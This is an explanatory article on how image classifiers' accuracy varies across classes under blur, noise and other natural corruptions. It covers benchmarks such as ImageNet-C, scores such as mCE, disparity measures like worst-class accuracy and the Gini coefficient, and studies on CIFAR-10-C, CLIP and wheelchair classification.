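# Per-class robustness disparities in image classifiers under blur and other natural corruptions

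## What are natural corruptions, and how is robustness to them scored?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a photograph one label from a fixed list. In *Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks*, Dodge and Karam (2016) gave a classifier a photograph of a Persian cat, which it labeled correctly. When they blurred the photograph slightly, the label changed to "toy poodle". When they added random noise instead, it changed to "chow-chow", another dog breed. The label stayed correct under JPEG compression and low contrast.

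Common corruptions, also called natural corruptions, are changes such as blur, noise, compression and low contrast that degrade an image without being designed to fool the model. Causes include poor camera focus and snowfall. These corruptions matter because developers mostly train and test classifiers on good photographs but then use them on images of any quality. People recognise corrupted images much better than classifiers do. When Dodge and Karam added enough noise to bring the average accuracy of four standard networks of the time below 20%, human observers could still recognise the pictures easily.

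Corruption robustness is a classifier's ability to keep labeling corrupted images correctly. It can vary by class. A classifier that gets 70% of blurred photographs right overall might get 90% of the trucks right and 30% of the cats. These differences are called per-class robustness disparities.

### Counting right and wrong answers

The last layer of a typical neural-network classifier gives every label a number between 0 and 1, and the numbers add up to 1. One can read them as probabilities or as the network's confidence. The label with the highest number is the top-1 prediction, and top-1 accuracy is the share of test images for which that label is correct. Top-5 accuracy is the share for which the correct label is among the five with the highest numbers. Dodge and Karam give the usual reason for using it, which is that a photograph may show several objects but have only one label.

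Blur can push the right answer a long way down this list. Vasiljevic, Chakrabarti and Shakhnarovich (2016), in *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks*, show a photograph whose true label came first, with high probability, while the image was sharp. After heavy simulated defocus it came sixth, so even the top-5 count loses it. No other label was very probable either. Across the whole test set the probabilities spread out as the blur grew, and at one of the image scales they tried, top-5 accuracy fell from 90.9% on sharp images to 61.0% under the heaviest defocus. (The network was VGG-16, and it had learned from sharp photographs only. These are results about the networks of 2016.)

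All of these figures pool the classes. The tool for pulling them apart is the confusion matrix, a table with one row for each true class and one column for each label that the model can give. Here is an invented one, for 300 blurred photographs:

| True class | Labelled cat | Labelled dog | Labelled truck | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 30 | 62 | 8 | 100 |
| Dog | 6 | 90 | 4 | 100 |
| Truck | 2 | 8 | 90 | 100 |
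| Predictions received | 38 | 160 | 102 | 300 |

The diagonal holds the correct answers, 210 out of 300, so top-1 accuracy is 70%. Each row gives the accuracy for one class, also called recall, which is 30% for cats and 90% for both dogs and trucks. Each column gives precision, the share of images the model assigns to a class that belong to it. The model labels 160 images "dog", but only 90 are dogs, a precision of 56%. By contrast, it seldom answers "cat", but is right 79% of the time when it does.

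"Dog" is an over-predicted class in this table because it receives 160 predictions for 100 images. Its 90% accuracy is therefore less impressive than it looks. A model that tends to predict "dog" whenever a picture is unclear will get most of the dogs right, but it will also mislabel cats as dogs. Per-class accuracy alone can't reveal this, so it helps to report precision too.

Real matrices have the same kind of structure. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) plotted one for uncorrupted images from CIFAR-10, a standard dataset with ten classes. Cat and dog had the lowest accuracies, and they conjecture that the two classes share too many features.

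### ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C

Researchers used to choose their own blurs and noise levels, which made results hard to compare and easy to cherry-pick. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced a standard list of 15 corruptions from four families, each at five severities. The corruptions were applied to the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, the photograph collection used in the annual recognition contest described in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng et al., 2014). The resulting dataset, ImageNet-C, contains 75 corrupted copies of the validation set.

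| Family | Corruptions, with AlexNet's average error |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian 88.6%, shot 89.4%, impulse 92.3% |
| Blur | defocus 82.0%, glass 82.6%, motion 78.6%, zoom 79.8% |
| Weather | snow 86.7%, frost 82.7%, fog 81.9%, brightness 56.5% |
| Digital | contrast 85.3%, elastic 64.6%, pixelate 71.8%, JPEG 60.7% |

The percentages are the top-1 error of AlexNet, a neural network from 2012, averaged over the five severities. On clean images its error is 43.5%.

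ImageNet has 1,000 classes, with 50 test images in each. CIFAR-10-C applies the same treatment to CIFAR-10, a set of images 32 pixels wide, which has ten classes with exactly 1,000 test images in each (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). At a single severity, classifying one more image correctly or incorrectly therefore changes a class's accuracy by 2 percentage points in ImageNet-C and by 0.1 in CIFAR-10-C. Pooling the severities adds no new photographs, since the CIFAR-10-C data release contains the same 10,000 test images at every severity (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019, *CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-10-P*).

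Severity is scaled separately for each corruption, from barely noticeable to devastating, so severity 3 fog is not necessarily as hard as severity 3 defocus. Several corruptions are partly random, so each image gets its own fog cloud, for example. ImageNet-C also stores its images as lightly compressed JPEGs, which adds slight compression damage to every image. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers to use the set only for testing and not to train on these corruptions, because it is meant to measure how a model handles damage that is new to it.

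The list of corruptions varies slightly between papers. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023) classes brightness as a digital corruption rather than a weather one. It also counts 19 corruptions in the CIFAR version, because it includes four (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation) that ImageNet-C sets aside for tuning models. Two average accuracies on CIFAR-10-C may therefore cover different sets of corruptions. The survey also describes newer test sets, such as ImageNet-3DCC, which accounts for scene geometry. ImageNet-C is still the usual reference, though there are doubts about how well it tests current models.

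### What each blur does to a picture

Most blurs replace each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it, and they differ in which pixels they include and how they weight them. All of them remove fine detail first and leave the coarse shapes. The strengths below come from YAMLE, a software library that contains an adapted copy of the benchmark's code.

Defocus blur turns every point of light into a small disc. As Vasiljevic and colleagues explain, the disc is an image of the lens opening, and it grows as the object moves away from the plane of focus. For ImageNet-sized pictures, its radius ranges from 3 pixels at severity 1 to 10 pixels at severity 5. The benchmark applies the same disc to the whole picture, whereas a real lens blurs objects differently depending on their distance.

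Motion blur smears the image in the direction that the camera or object moved while the shutter was open. It blurs edges that lie across the movement but leaves edges parallel to it fairly sharp. The code sets the angle at random for each image.

Zoom blur imitates the effect of a camera moving quickly towards its subject. The code averages the picture with slightly enlarged copies of itself, up to 10% larger at severity 1 and 30% at severity 5. Objects near the edge of the frame streak outwards, while those in the middle stay fairly sharp.

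Glass blur imitates the view through a frosted window. It blurs the image, randomly swaps pixels with others a few places away, and then blurs the image again, which leaves outlines ragged as well as soft.

Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it, with weights that fall off with distance along a bell curve. The width of the curve, σ, sets the strength of the blur. Gaussian blur is one of the extra corruptions, not one of the main fifteen. In Dodge and Karam's example, the classifier labelled a Persian cat as a toy poodle at σ = 2. The YAMLE code uses this value for severity 2 of 5 on ImageNet-sized pictures, which is a fairly mild setting.

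For CIFAR-10 pictures, the defocus disc is much smaller, at 0.3 to 1.5 pixels. Relative to picture width, though, the disc at the top severity is nearly the same size as in ImageNet-C, at between 4% and 5%.

### Corruption error, mCE and relative mCE

A model tested on ImageNet-C produces 75 error rates, and Hendrycks and Dietterich boil them down in two steps. Write $E^{f}_{s,c}$ for the top-1 error of model $f$ under corruption $c$ at severity $s$. The corruption error (CE) adds up the model's five errors for one corruption and divides them by AlexNet's five:

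$$\mathrm{CE}^{f}_{c}=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{f}_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the plain average over the fifteen corruptions:

$$\mathrm{mCE}^{f}=\frac{1}{15}\sum_{c}\mathrm{CE}^{f}_{c}$$

Authors usually write both as percentages. AlexNet scores 100 by construction, and lower is better.

ResNet-50, a common baseline network, has a CE of 75% for defocus blur. AlexNet's average error on that corruption is 82.0%, so ResNet-50 misclassifies about 61.5% of the defocused images, compared with 23.9% of the clean ones. Its mCE over all fifteen corruptions is 76.7%.

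Dividing a classifier's error by AlexNet's corrects for differences in difficulty between corruptions. AlexNet fails on 92.3% of images with impulse noise and 56.5% of images with altered brightness, but in a raw average a 50% error would count as equally good on both. Hendrycks and Dietterich write that "any baseline will do", and a baseline that always fails would give the raw average. Using AlexNet as the baseline also gives more weight to progress on the easier corruptions. Removing one percentage point of error lowers the CE by 1.8 points for brightness but only by 1.1 points for impulse noise.

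There is another complication, which is that a low mCE may just reflect a better classifier all round. If a model makes few errors on clean images, it will probably make fewer on blurred ones too, without being any more resistant to blur. The relative corruption error therefore subtracts the clean error first:

$$\mathrm{Relative\ CE}^{f}_{c}=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E^{f}_{s,c}-E^{f}_{\mathrm{clean}}\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{s,c}-E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{\mathrm{clean}}\right)}$$

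The relative mCE is the average of the relative corruption error over the fifteen corruptions. Under defocus blur, ResNet-50's error rises by about 37.6 points and AlexNet's by 38.5. Over all corruptions, ResNet-50 has a relative mCE of 105.0%, slightly worse than AlexNet's, although its mCE is much better. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that better clean accuracy explained most of the apparent gain in robustness from AlexNet to ResNet-50.

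A network can also be less accurate on clean images and still do better on both scores. DenseNet-121, another of the tested networks, makes more errors than ResNet-50 on clean images (25.6% against 23.9%) but has a better mCE (73.4%) and a clearly better relative mCE (92.8%).

### Average damage and worst-case damage

A large related literature studies adversarial examples, which are images altered on purpose to fool a model. The attacker searches for the small change to each image that does the most harm to a given model, and adversarial robustness is the model's accuracy on the altered images. Corruption robustness is an average over a list of changes not fitted to the model. The two are related. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that one adversarial defence, which attackers had already got around, still made a network's predictions much steadier under ordinary disturbances. But a ranking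 of classes by adversarial robustness can't simply replace a ranking by robustness to defocus blur.

### Class drop and class profile

Two more terms put the classes back into the picture. A class profile is the list of a model's per-class accuracies under one condition, such as defocus blur at severity 3. For the invented matrix above the profile is 30% for cats, 90% for dogs and 90% for trucks. The class drop is what a class loses on the way there from clean images:

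$$\mathrm{drop}_{k}=\mathrm{accuracy}_{k}(\mathrm{clean})-\mathrm{accuracy}_{k}(c,s)$$

Suppose the same model correctly classifies 85% of the cats, 93% of the dogs and 95% of the trucks in sharp photographs. The drops in accuracy are then 55, 3 and 5 percentage points. Because the classes are equally large, the average drop of 21 points equals the fall in overall accuracy, from 91% to 70%.

The profile and the drop can rank classes differently. A class that falls from 95% to 60% accuracy loses 35 points, while one that falls from 50% to 40% loses only 10 but is still less accurate under corruption. A class with low clean accuracy has fewer points to lose, so a small drop doesn't prove robustness, and it helps to know both numbers.

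Neither mCE nor relative mCE shows how errors differ between classes, because every $E$ in the formulas is an error rate over the test images of all classes together. The public ImageNet-C leaderboard, reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists each method's mCE and clean error. A ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix has an mCE of 53.6% and a clean error of 24.2%. It is much more robust than the ordinary ResNet-50, with almost no loss of clean accuracy, but the entry does not show how the gain is spread over the 1,000 classes.

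## How can one robustness score hide the failure of a class?

Suppose two classifiers label the same defocused photographs, with an equal number from each of ten classes. Model A labels 70% of each class correctly, while Model B labels 80% correctly in eight classes and 30% in the other two. Both have an overall accuracy of 70%, because B's 10-point leads in eight classes offset its 40-point deficits in two. A and B will therefore get the same defocus blur score on any metric calculated from overall accuracy, such as mCE. But if the two weak classes are cats and dogs, B will mislabel most of a pet owner's defocused photographs of them.

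### Telling the two models apart

With ten classes, one can simply read the class profile. With 1,000 that gets tedious, so researchers boil the profile down to a few numbers. Write $a_1,\dots,a_K$ for the accuracies on $K$ classes and $\bar a$ for their mean. Three common summaries are the standard deviation $\sigma$, the harmonic mean $H$ and the Gini coefficient $G$, which economists use to measure inequality of income:

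$$\sigma=\sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}(a_k-\bar a)^2},\qquad H=\frac{K}{\sum_k 1/a_k},\qquad G=\frac{\sum_i\sum_j|a_i-a_j|}{2K^2\,\bar a}$$

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 70% | 70% |
| Worst-class accuracy | 70% | 30% |
| Range (best class minus worst) | 0 points | 50 points |
| Standard deviation | 0 points | 20 points |
| Standard deviation divided by the mean | 0 | 0.29 |
| Harmonic mean | 70% | 60% |
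| Gini coefficient | 0 | 0.11 |

Every row except the first separates the two models, but each has a blind spot.

Worst-class accuracy depends on a single class, so B would score 30% whether it failed on one class or nine. A model with 31% accuracy on all ten classes would score higher, however well B did on its other classes.

The range, standard deviation and Gini coefficient measure spread, so they can be the same whether a few classes are unusually bad or unusually good. In two more invented examples, model C has 65% accuracy on eight classes and 90% on two, while model D has 75% on eight and 50% on two. Both average 70%, with a range of 25 points, a standard deviation of 10 points and a Gini coefficient of 0.06. A user would care whether the two outlying classes are strong or weak, and worst-class accuracy shows this difference (65% for C against 50% for D). Measures of spread also give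 a perfect score to a model that gets 10% right on every class.

Dividing the standard deviation by the mean makes a gap count for more when accuracy is low. A standard deviation of 20 points gives a ratio of 0.29 when the mean is 70% and 0.57 when it is 35%. This matters under corruption because the mean falls as severity rises. However, the ratio also depends on whether it is computed from accuracies or error rates. B's error rates have the same standard deviation of 20 points but a mean of 30%, so their ratio is 0.67 instead of 0.29. The Gini coefficient has the same problem, since it is 0.11 for B's accuracies and 0.27 for its error rates.

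The harmonic mean reflects both the average accuracy and its spread across classes, and it gives the most weight to the weak classes. Raising one class from 30% to 40% lowers the sum of reciprocals six times as much as raising one from 80% to 90%. However, a single class with no correct answers makes the harmonic mean zero, however accurate the others are, which could easily happen on a benchmark with 1,000 classes and heavy blur.

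### How little one class weighs

In the ten-class example, each class contributes a tenth of the overall accuracy. In ImageNet-C each contributes a thousandth, and mCE then averages several more times:

1. Within a class, the 50 images give one accuracy.
2. The 1,000 class accuracies give one top-1 accuracy for a corruption at one severity.
3. The five severities give one corruption error.
4. The fifteen corruption errors give the mCE.

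A single mCE therefore condenses 75,000 class accuracies.

If one class falls from 70% to 0% accuracy under defocus blur, at every severity, and nothing else changes, the model gets 35 more images wrong out of 50,000. Its top-1 accuracy under defocus blur therefore falls by 0.07 percentage points. AlexNet's average error under defocus blur is 82.0%, so the corruption error rises by 0.07 / 0.820, or about 0.085 points. The mCE averages fifteen corruption errors, so it rises by only about 0.006 points. Hendrycks and Dietterich print mCE to one decimal place, and about nine classes would have to fail this way to raise it by 0.05, half of the last printed digit. If the one class fell from 70% to 0% under all fifteen corruptions, the mCE would rise by about 0.09. On CIFAR-10-C, the same fall in one class under defocus blur would lower accuracy under that blur by 7 points, which people would probably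 notice.

Averaging over severities can also hide a sudden failure. A class with 90% accuracy at severities 1 to 4 and 0% at severity 5 has the same average, 72%, as a class that stays at 72% throughout. *CNS-Bench* (2025) provides evidence of a similar problem for whole models. The benchmark tests classifiers on generated images with gradually stronger effects, such as snow or a cartoon style, and its supplementary material also compares several networks at seven levels of the contrast corruption from ImageNet-C. The ranking of the networks changes from level to level, which a global average doesn't show. Averaging would hide the same kind of variation between classes.

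Opposite changes in class accuracy also cancel out. If a new training method raises accuracy on trucks by 20 points and lowers it on cats by 20, overall accuracy doesn't change. If the gains are slightly larger than the losses, the method can look like an improvement.

This has happened on clean images. CLIP, a model trained to match pictures from the web with their captions, classifies a photograph by comparing it with a short text for each label, such as "a photo of a dog". In *Investigating the Limitation of CLIP Models*, Shao, Shi and colleagues (2023) found that one version, given only the bare class names, reached 64.1% accuracy on ImageNet while misclassifying every image in ten classes. They then compared a single sentence template with a combination of many hand-written templates. They measured performance on the weakest classes with the worst-$k$ average, the mean of the $k$ lowest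 class accuracies. This equals the worst-class accuracy when $k=1$ and the ordinary mean when $k=K$, the number of classes.

| Classes in the average | One template | Many templates |
|---|---|---|
| Worst 10 | 3.2% | 1.2% |
| Worst 20 | 6.4% | 4.5% |
| Worst 50 | 13.3% | 12.0% |
| Worst 100 | 20.9% | 21.3% |
| All (overall accuracy) | 66.8% | 68.2% |

The combination raises overall accuracy by about 1.5 points. It makes the worst 50 classes slightly worse but the worst 100 slightly better, so whether it helps the weak classes depends on how many classes count as weak. The differences are also small. Ten ImageNet classes have 500 test images in total, so the fall from 3.2% to 1.2% is a difference of ten images. With a larger version of CLIP, the same change of templates raised all of these averages. This is good evidence that average accuracy and accuracy on the weak classes can move in opposite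 directions, but not that combining prompts generally hurts weak classes.

### Which class lost most?

Which class blur harms most can depend on the measure used. If one class falls from 95% to 75% accuracy and another falls from 50% to 35%, the first has the larger class drop, but the second has the lower accuracy under blur. There are also two other measures to choose from.

| Measure | 95% → 75% | 50% → 35% | Worse off |
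|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under blur | 75% | 35% | Second class |
| Absolute drop | 20 points | 15 points | First class |
| Relative drop (drop divided by clean accuracy) | 21% | 30% | Second class |
| Error ratio (blurred error divided by clean error) | 5.0 | 1.3 | First class |

All three measures are valid. The absolute drop (the class drop) adds up across classes, so one can work out how much of the fall in overall accuracy each class accounts for. The relative drop compares the loss with the class's initial accuracy, which suits comparisons between classes of very different difficulty. The error ratio is closest to what someone relying on the model would experience. In the first class, for example, the share of wrong answers rises from one in twenty to one in four.

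However, the error ratio is unreliable for easy classes. If the model misclassifies one of a class's 50 clean images and two of the blurred ones, its errors have doubled, although the difference is only one image. If it makes no errors on the clean images, the ratio is undefined. With 50 images per class, a ranking by error ratio can put the easiest classes at the top because of very few errors.

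The names of published scores don't always make clear which kind of drop they use. Relative mCE, despite its name, starts from absolute drops. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) scored 326 ImageNet models on nine qualities. They measured corruption robustness as accuracy on ImageNet-C divided by clean accuracy, which equals one minus the relative drop. Calculating absolute and relative drops for each class will produce two different lists of fragile classes. The simplest solution is to report clean and corrupted accuracy side by side, so that readers can compute whichever measure they need.

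### Scores that keep the classes in view

Several groups have argued for reporting more than the average. Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022) say in *Classifiers Should Do Well Even on Their Worst Classes* that a single number is too incomplete even on a fixed test set, because a model that is accurate overall may do unexpectedly badly on particular classes. They propose a range of worst-case measures that need no new images. Some of these use superclasses, groups of related classes such as all the dog breeds, to check whether a model is exceptionally bad at one whole group.

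*No One Left Behind* (2023) makes a similar point about long-tailed data, where some classes have many training images and others have few. Average accuracy on a balanced test set hardly drops when a few classes score zero, so the paper recommends improving the lowest per-class recall and the harmonic mean of all the recalls. Researchers often sort classes into "many", "medium" and "few" by the number of training images, and report an average for each group. But the classes with few images aren't necessarily the least accurate, so a group's average can still hide a failing class.

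Hesse and colleagues included a score for spread, called class balance. They subtract the standard deviation of the class accuracies from 1, do the same for the model's average confidence in each class, and combine the two results with a geometric mean. Two well-known models in their study, ResNet-50 and a large CLIP model, look like a real version of A and B. Both have a clean accuracy of 76%, but class balance is 0.75 for ResNet-50 and 0.89 for the CLIP model. Because the score mixes accuracy with confidence, we can't tell from it how much of the gap comes from accuracy. Class balance was also measured only on clean images, so it doesn't show which model's accuracy is more even across classes under blur.

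The most developed set of disparity measures comes from work on attacks. *GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026) measures disparities in certified adversarial robustness, a guaranteed minimum on how much an attacker must change an image before the model's label changes. The score for each image runs from 0, when the model already mislabels it, to about 1.25. The paper averages these scores within each class, then summarises the class averages by their range, Gini coefficient, lowest value, and mean minus a penalty proportional to the range. The same formulas would work just as well on accuracies under blur. With the paper's penalty weight of 0.5, the penalised mean would be 70 for model A and 70 − 0.5 × 50 = 45 for model B.

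Shah and colleagues applied these measures to 22 models built to resist attacks. They report that models with higher overall robustness tend to have larger gaps between classes, and take this as evidence of a tension between robustness and fairness. That conclusion rests on the range. Their own tables also contain the Gini coefficients, and those mostly point the other way. Two of the CIFAR-10 models make the conflict clear:

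| Model | Mean score | Range | Gini | Worst class | Best class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu2020 | 0.105 | 0.111 | 0.194 | 0.047 | 0.158 |
| Augustin2020 | 0.488 | 0.435 | 0.142 | 0.218 | 0.652 |

Wu2020 is the fairest of the seventeen CIFAR-10 models by range and Augustin2020 the least fair, but Augustin2020 is the more equal of the two by the Gini coefficient. Augustin2020's worst class also scores higher than Wu2020's best class, so every class scores higher with Augustin2020. Wu2020's range is small mainly because all its scores are low. The range can also shrink under severe blur, because accuracy may be poor in every class. A narrower range at severity 5 than at severity 3 then wouldn't mean that the model had become fairer in any useful sense.

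The range has another weakness when there are many classes. For the five ImageNet models in the study, it lies between 1.13 and 1.23, close to the maximum of 1.25, because among 1,000 classes at least one nearly always scores near the top and another near zero. The penalty then exceeds the mean, so all five penalised scores are negative. For ImageNet-C, a worst-$k$ average would probably be more informative than a range.

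### When the average is the right figure

Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as the average probability of a correct label, with each corruption weighted by how often it occurs in the real world. This average is still the right measure for someone who wants to know how likely the next photograph is to be labelled correctly, provided that the test set has the same mix of classes and corruptions as future photographs. If all errors are also equally harmful, minimising the average error minimises the total harm.

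The average is stable as well. One photograph changes top-1 accuracy on ImageNet by 0.002 points but changes the accuracy of its own class by 2 points, so chance affects the worst-class figure much more. The average also gives some indication of how much accuracy varies between classes. Hesse and colleagues found a strong correlation between clean accuracy and class balance across their 326 models, partly because a mean near 100% leaves little room for weak classes. The standard deviation across classes can be as high as 46 points at a mean of 70%, but can't exceed 22 at a mean of 95%. Corruption lowers accuracy into a range where classes can differ more, so the average is a poorer guide to disparity on corrupted images.

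The choice between A and B depends on the two assumptions about how often each class appears and how much each error matters. The two weak classes make up 20% of the test images. If they make up 5% of the photographs the model classifies in use, B's accuracy rises to 77.5% and it is the better model. If they make up 60%, B's accuracy falls to 50%. A's accuracy stays at 70% in both cases.

Unequal harm from errors has a similar effect. In a batch of 100 photographs with the original mix, A and B each make 30 errors, but on the two classes where B is weak, A makes 6 and B makes 14. If an error on those classes does five times as much harm as any other, A's errors do 54 units of harm and B's do 86. A weighted average handles both problems, but to compute one, a user needs the per-class accuracies as well as the class frequencies and the harm done by each kind of error.

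## How far apart are classes under the same corruption?

Accuracy already differs widely between classes on clean images. *Classes Are Not Equal* (Cui, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) measured per-class accuracy on datasets with roughly equal numbers of training images per class, so that rare classes couldn't explain the differences. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 correctly labelled every test photograph of an ostrich but only 8 of the 50 photographs of a screen (16%).

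| Dataset | Model | Overall | Best class | Worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 77.8% | 100% | 16% |
| ImageNet | ViT-B | 83.6% | 100% | 20% |
| ImageNet | CLIP (ResNet-50 version) | 59.8% | 100% | 0% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50 | 79.8% | 98% | 51% |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet-34-10 | 81.7% | 98% | 57% |

ViT-B is a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a grid of patches. It is almost 6 points more accurate overall than the ResNet-50, but its worst-class accuracy is only 4 points higher. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, with 100 test images in each.

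The best and worst of 1,000 classes are bound to be extreme, so Cui and colleagues also split the classes into an easy, a medium and a hard third. ResNet-50 averaged 93.1% on the easy third and 59.4% on the hard third. That 34-point gap slightly overstates the disparity, because they used a ResNet-50 to sort the classes, and some classes will have landed in the hard third by chance. ViT-B, which they did not use for sorting, still had a gap of 26.5 points between the same thirds.

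The supplement to *Classes Are Not Equal* adds five datasets of classes that look alike, such as car models and pet breeds. A ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet reached at least 98% accuracy on the best class of each dataset, and between 39% and 56% on the worst. The flower dataset is imbalanced, with between 40 and 258 images per class. The food dataset is a better test because it has 750 training and 250 test images for every dish. Its best class scored 99.2% and its worst 48.4%.

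### Is the last layer to blame?

The earlier layers of a network turn an image into a list of numbers, called its representation. The last layer has a list of weights for each class and scores the class by how well those weights match the representation. If some classes have larger weights, the network can score them higher regardless of what the image shows. This happens on long-tailed data, where the common classes end up with larger weights. Retraining only the last layer on balanced samples improves accuracy on the rare classes.

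Cui and colleagues found no such bias on ImageNet, where the weights of all classes were about equally large. They then ran two tests without the trained last layer. In the first, they labelled each test image by a vote among the 20 training images with the most similar representations. In the second, they trained networks with a fixed last layer, in which all classes had weights of the same size and every pair of classes was separated by the same angle. Accuracy was still extremely uneven across classes in both tests, so they concluded that the problem lies in the representation.

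Models do badly on some classes partly because ImageNet gives each image only one label, even when a photograph shows both a keyboard and a monitor. On ImageNet-ReaL, a relabelled test set that allows several correct labels per image, the accuracy of the worst class rose from 16% to 45%. About a third of the 84-point gap between the best and worst classes therefore comes from the labelling. Hard classes also tend to vary more in appearance. For example, an image of velvet may show a bag or a dress, whereas most ostriches look alike.

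Cui and colleagues also derived an equation for how a class loses accuracy. Once training has converged, the model's probabilities on the training images satisfy

$$T_k+F_k=N_k$$

where $N_k$ is the number of images in class $k$, $T_k$ is the total probability that the model gives label $k$ on those images, and $F_k$ is the total probability that it gives label $k$ on images of other classes. The reason is that each image pushes the model's score for label $k$ by the difference between the predicted probability and the correct value (1 or 0), and these pushes must cancel out when the model stops changing. If all classes are the same size, a class that attracts a lot of misplaced probability must lose just as much on its own images. Hard classes fit this pattern, and Cui and colleagues argue that the false matches drown out the learning of the true ones.

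The equation would also hold if poor recognition caused the false matches, so it can't show which causes the other. It also applies only to the training images, and on corrupted images the sum can be much larger or smaller than $N_k$.

### One network on CIFAR-10-C

The most direct study of how classes differ under natural corruptions is probably still a short passage at the end of a 2020 paper mainly about adversarial attacks. In it, Benz and colleagues tested ResNet56, a 56-layer network, on several corruptions from CIFAR-10-C.

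| Condition | Mean accuracy | Fall from clean |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 93.7% | |
| Brightness | 91.9% | 1.8 points |
| Fog | 86.5% | 7.2 points |
| Defocus blur | 79.8% | 13.9 points |
| Contrast | 75.0% | 18.7 points |
| Frost | 74.2% | 19.5 points |
| Adversarial attack | 59.5% | 34.2 points |
| Gaussian noise | 41.6% | 52.1 points |

The paper lists nine conditions but only eight averages. The table matches them in order, so the ninth condition, pixelate, has no average. The passage also doesn't give the severity.

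Dog was the weakest class under most of the natural corruptions, and clearly so under frost and pixelate, whereas cat was the weakest under adversarial attack. Frog had by far the highest accuracy under Gaussian noise, but only because the network also labelled many images of other classes "frog". Benz and colleagues plotted each class's deviation from the mean, but their text doesn't include per-class accuracies for the corruptions.

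Cats also do badly in later work on adversarial attacks. Shah and colleagues found that cat was the worst class in 13 of their 17 CIFAR-10 models, and automobile the best in 10. In *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025), the most vulnerable classes of a ResNet-18 under attack were cat and deer. Under frost, however, the ResNet56 had the most trouble with dogs, so someone who used the adversarial results to decide which class to protect against frost would choose the wrong one.

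The switch from cat to dog may matter less than it appears to, because networks often confuse the two. If frost makes a network slightly more likely to answer "cat" when the image is ambiguous, cats gain accuracy and dogs lose it, even if frost hides the features of both equally well. The precision of the two labels would help to distinguish this bias from greater damage to dog features, but Benz and colleagues don't report it. The result also comes from a single network, and another with the same overall accuracy might have a different weakest class. It is good evidence that a ranking of classes under attack can fail to hold under natural corruption, but much weaker evidence that the dog class is generally fragile.

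### Class-level results from 2025 and 2026

*Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) reports average and worst-class accuracy on CIFAR-10 images with Gaussian noise or altered colour channels. It tests ResNet-18 models trained with four methods for resisting adversarial attacks. Under noise, the model trained with one of these methods, RSLAD, averaged 74.2% accuracy but reached only 49.3% on its worst class. Across all four methods, worst-class accuracy was 20 to 25 points below the average under noise and 14 to 17 points below it under the colour change.

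A method's benefit for the weakest class depended on the corruption. Fair-ARD, which is designed to even out accuracy across classes, had a worst-class accuracy 4.5 points higher than RSLAD's under noise but 1.5 points lower under the colour change. The table doesn't name the worst class or give clean accuracies, so it's unclear how much of the gap between classes existed before the noise was added. It could be a large part, since models trained to resist attacks often have wide gaps on clean images.

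Recent papers on CLIP-type models mostly report averages over classes. *Mind the Gap* (2025) gives CLIP's average accuracy on ImageNet-C at severity 3 as 42.0% under defocus blur and 38.2% under frost. *Uniformity First* (2025) tests an open version of CLIP on all fifteen corruptions and also reports aggregate measures. *Technical note on* (2026) tests CLIP, a ResNet-50 and DINOv3, a self-supervised model (trained on images without labels), on seven CIFAR-10-C corruptions. Its tables break down results by corruption and severity but not by class.

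A per-class study of CLIP would need to report more than each class's drop in accuracy, because the CLIP models that Cui and colleagues tested already had a worst-class accuracy of 0% on clean ImageNet, which blur can't lower.

### Wheelchairs, cells and traffic signs

Applied studies often have fewer classes, and confusing two of them can have obvious consequences. Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification*, tested whether a classifier could tell manual wheelchairs from powered ones, so that an automated vehicle could prepare for boarding. The test set had 147 photographs of manual wheelchairs and 47 of powered ones. They applied Gaussian blur with a width σ of 0.5 to 4 pixels, either before or after shrinking the image to the network's input size.

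Their main score is macro-F1, the unweighted average of each class's F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of its precision and recall. The results for blurred images below are for σ = 4 after resizing, the condition in which all four models did worst.

| Model | Manual recall, clean | Powered recall, clean | Clean gap | Macro-F1, clean | Macro-F1, blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 94.8% | 83.7% | 11.1 points | 0.892 | 0.598 |
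| ResNet-50 | 91.0% | 78.0% | 13.0 points | 0.838 | 0.522 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 87.9% | 69.5% | 18.4 points | 0.779 | 0.476 |
| SigLIP 2 | 80.3% | 61.0% | 19.3 points | 0.690 | 0.529 |

(The manual recalls for ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-B0 follow from the balanced accuracies in the paper, which are the averages of the two recalls.)

All four models recognised powered wheelchairs less reliably than manual ones on clean images. Blur made the models worse, but the published blur results contain only macro-F1, which can't show whether the gap grew. On this test set, always predicting "manual" would score 0.43 with a 100-point gap in recall between the classes, while guessing between the classes with equal probability would score about 0.46 with no gap on average. EfficientNet-B0's score of 0.476 is close to both. These failures would affect a passenger with a powered wheelchair very differently,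 and reporting recall for each class at each blur level would have distinguished them.

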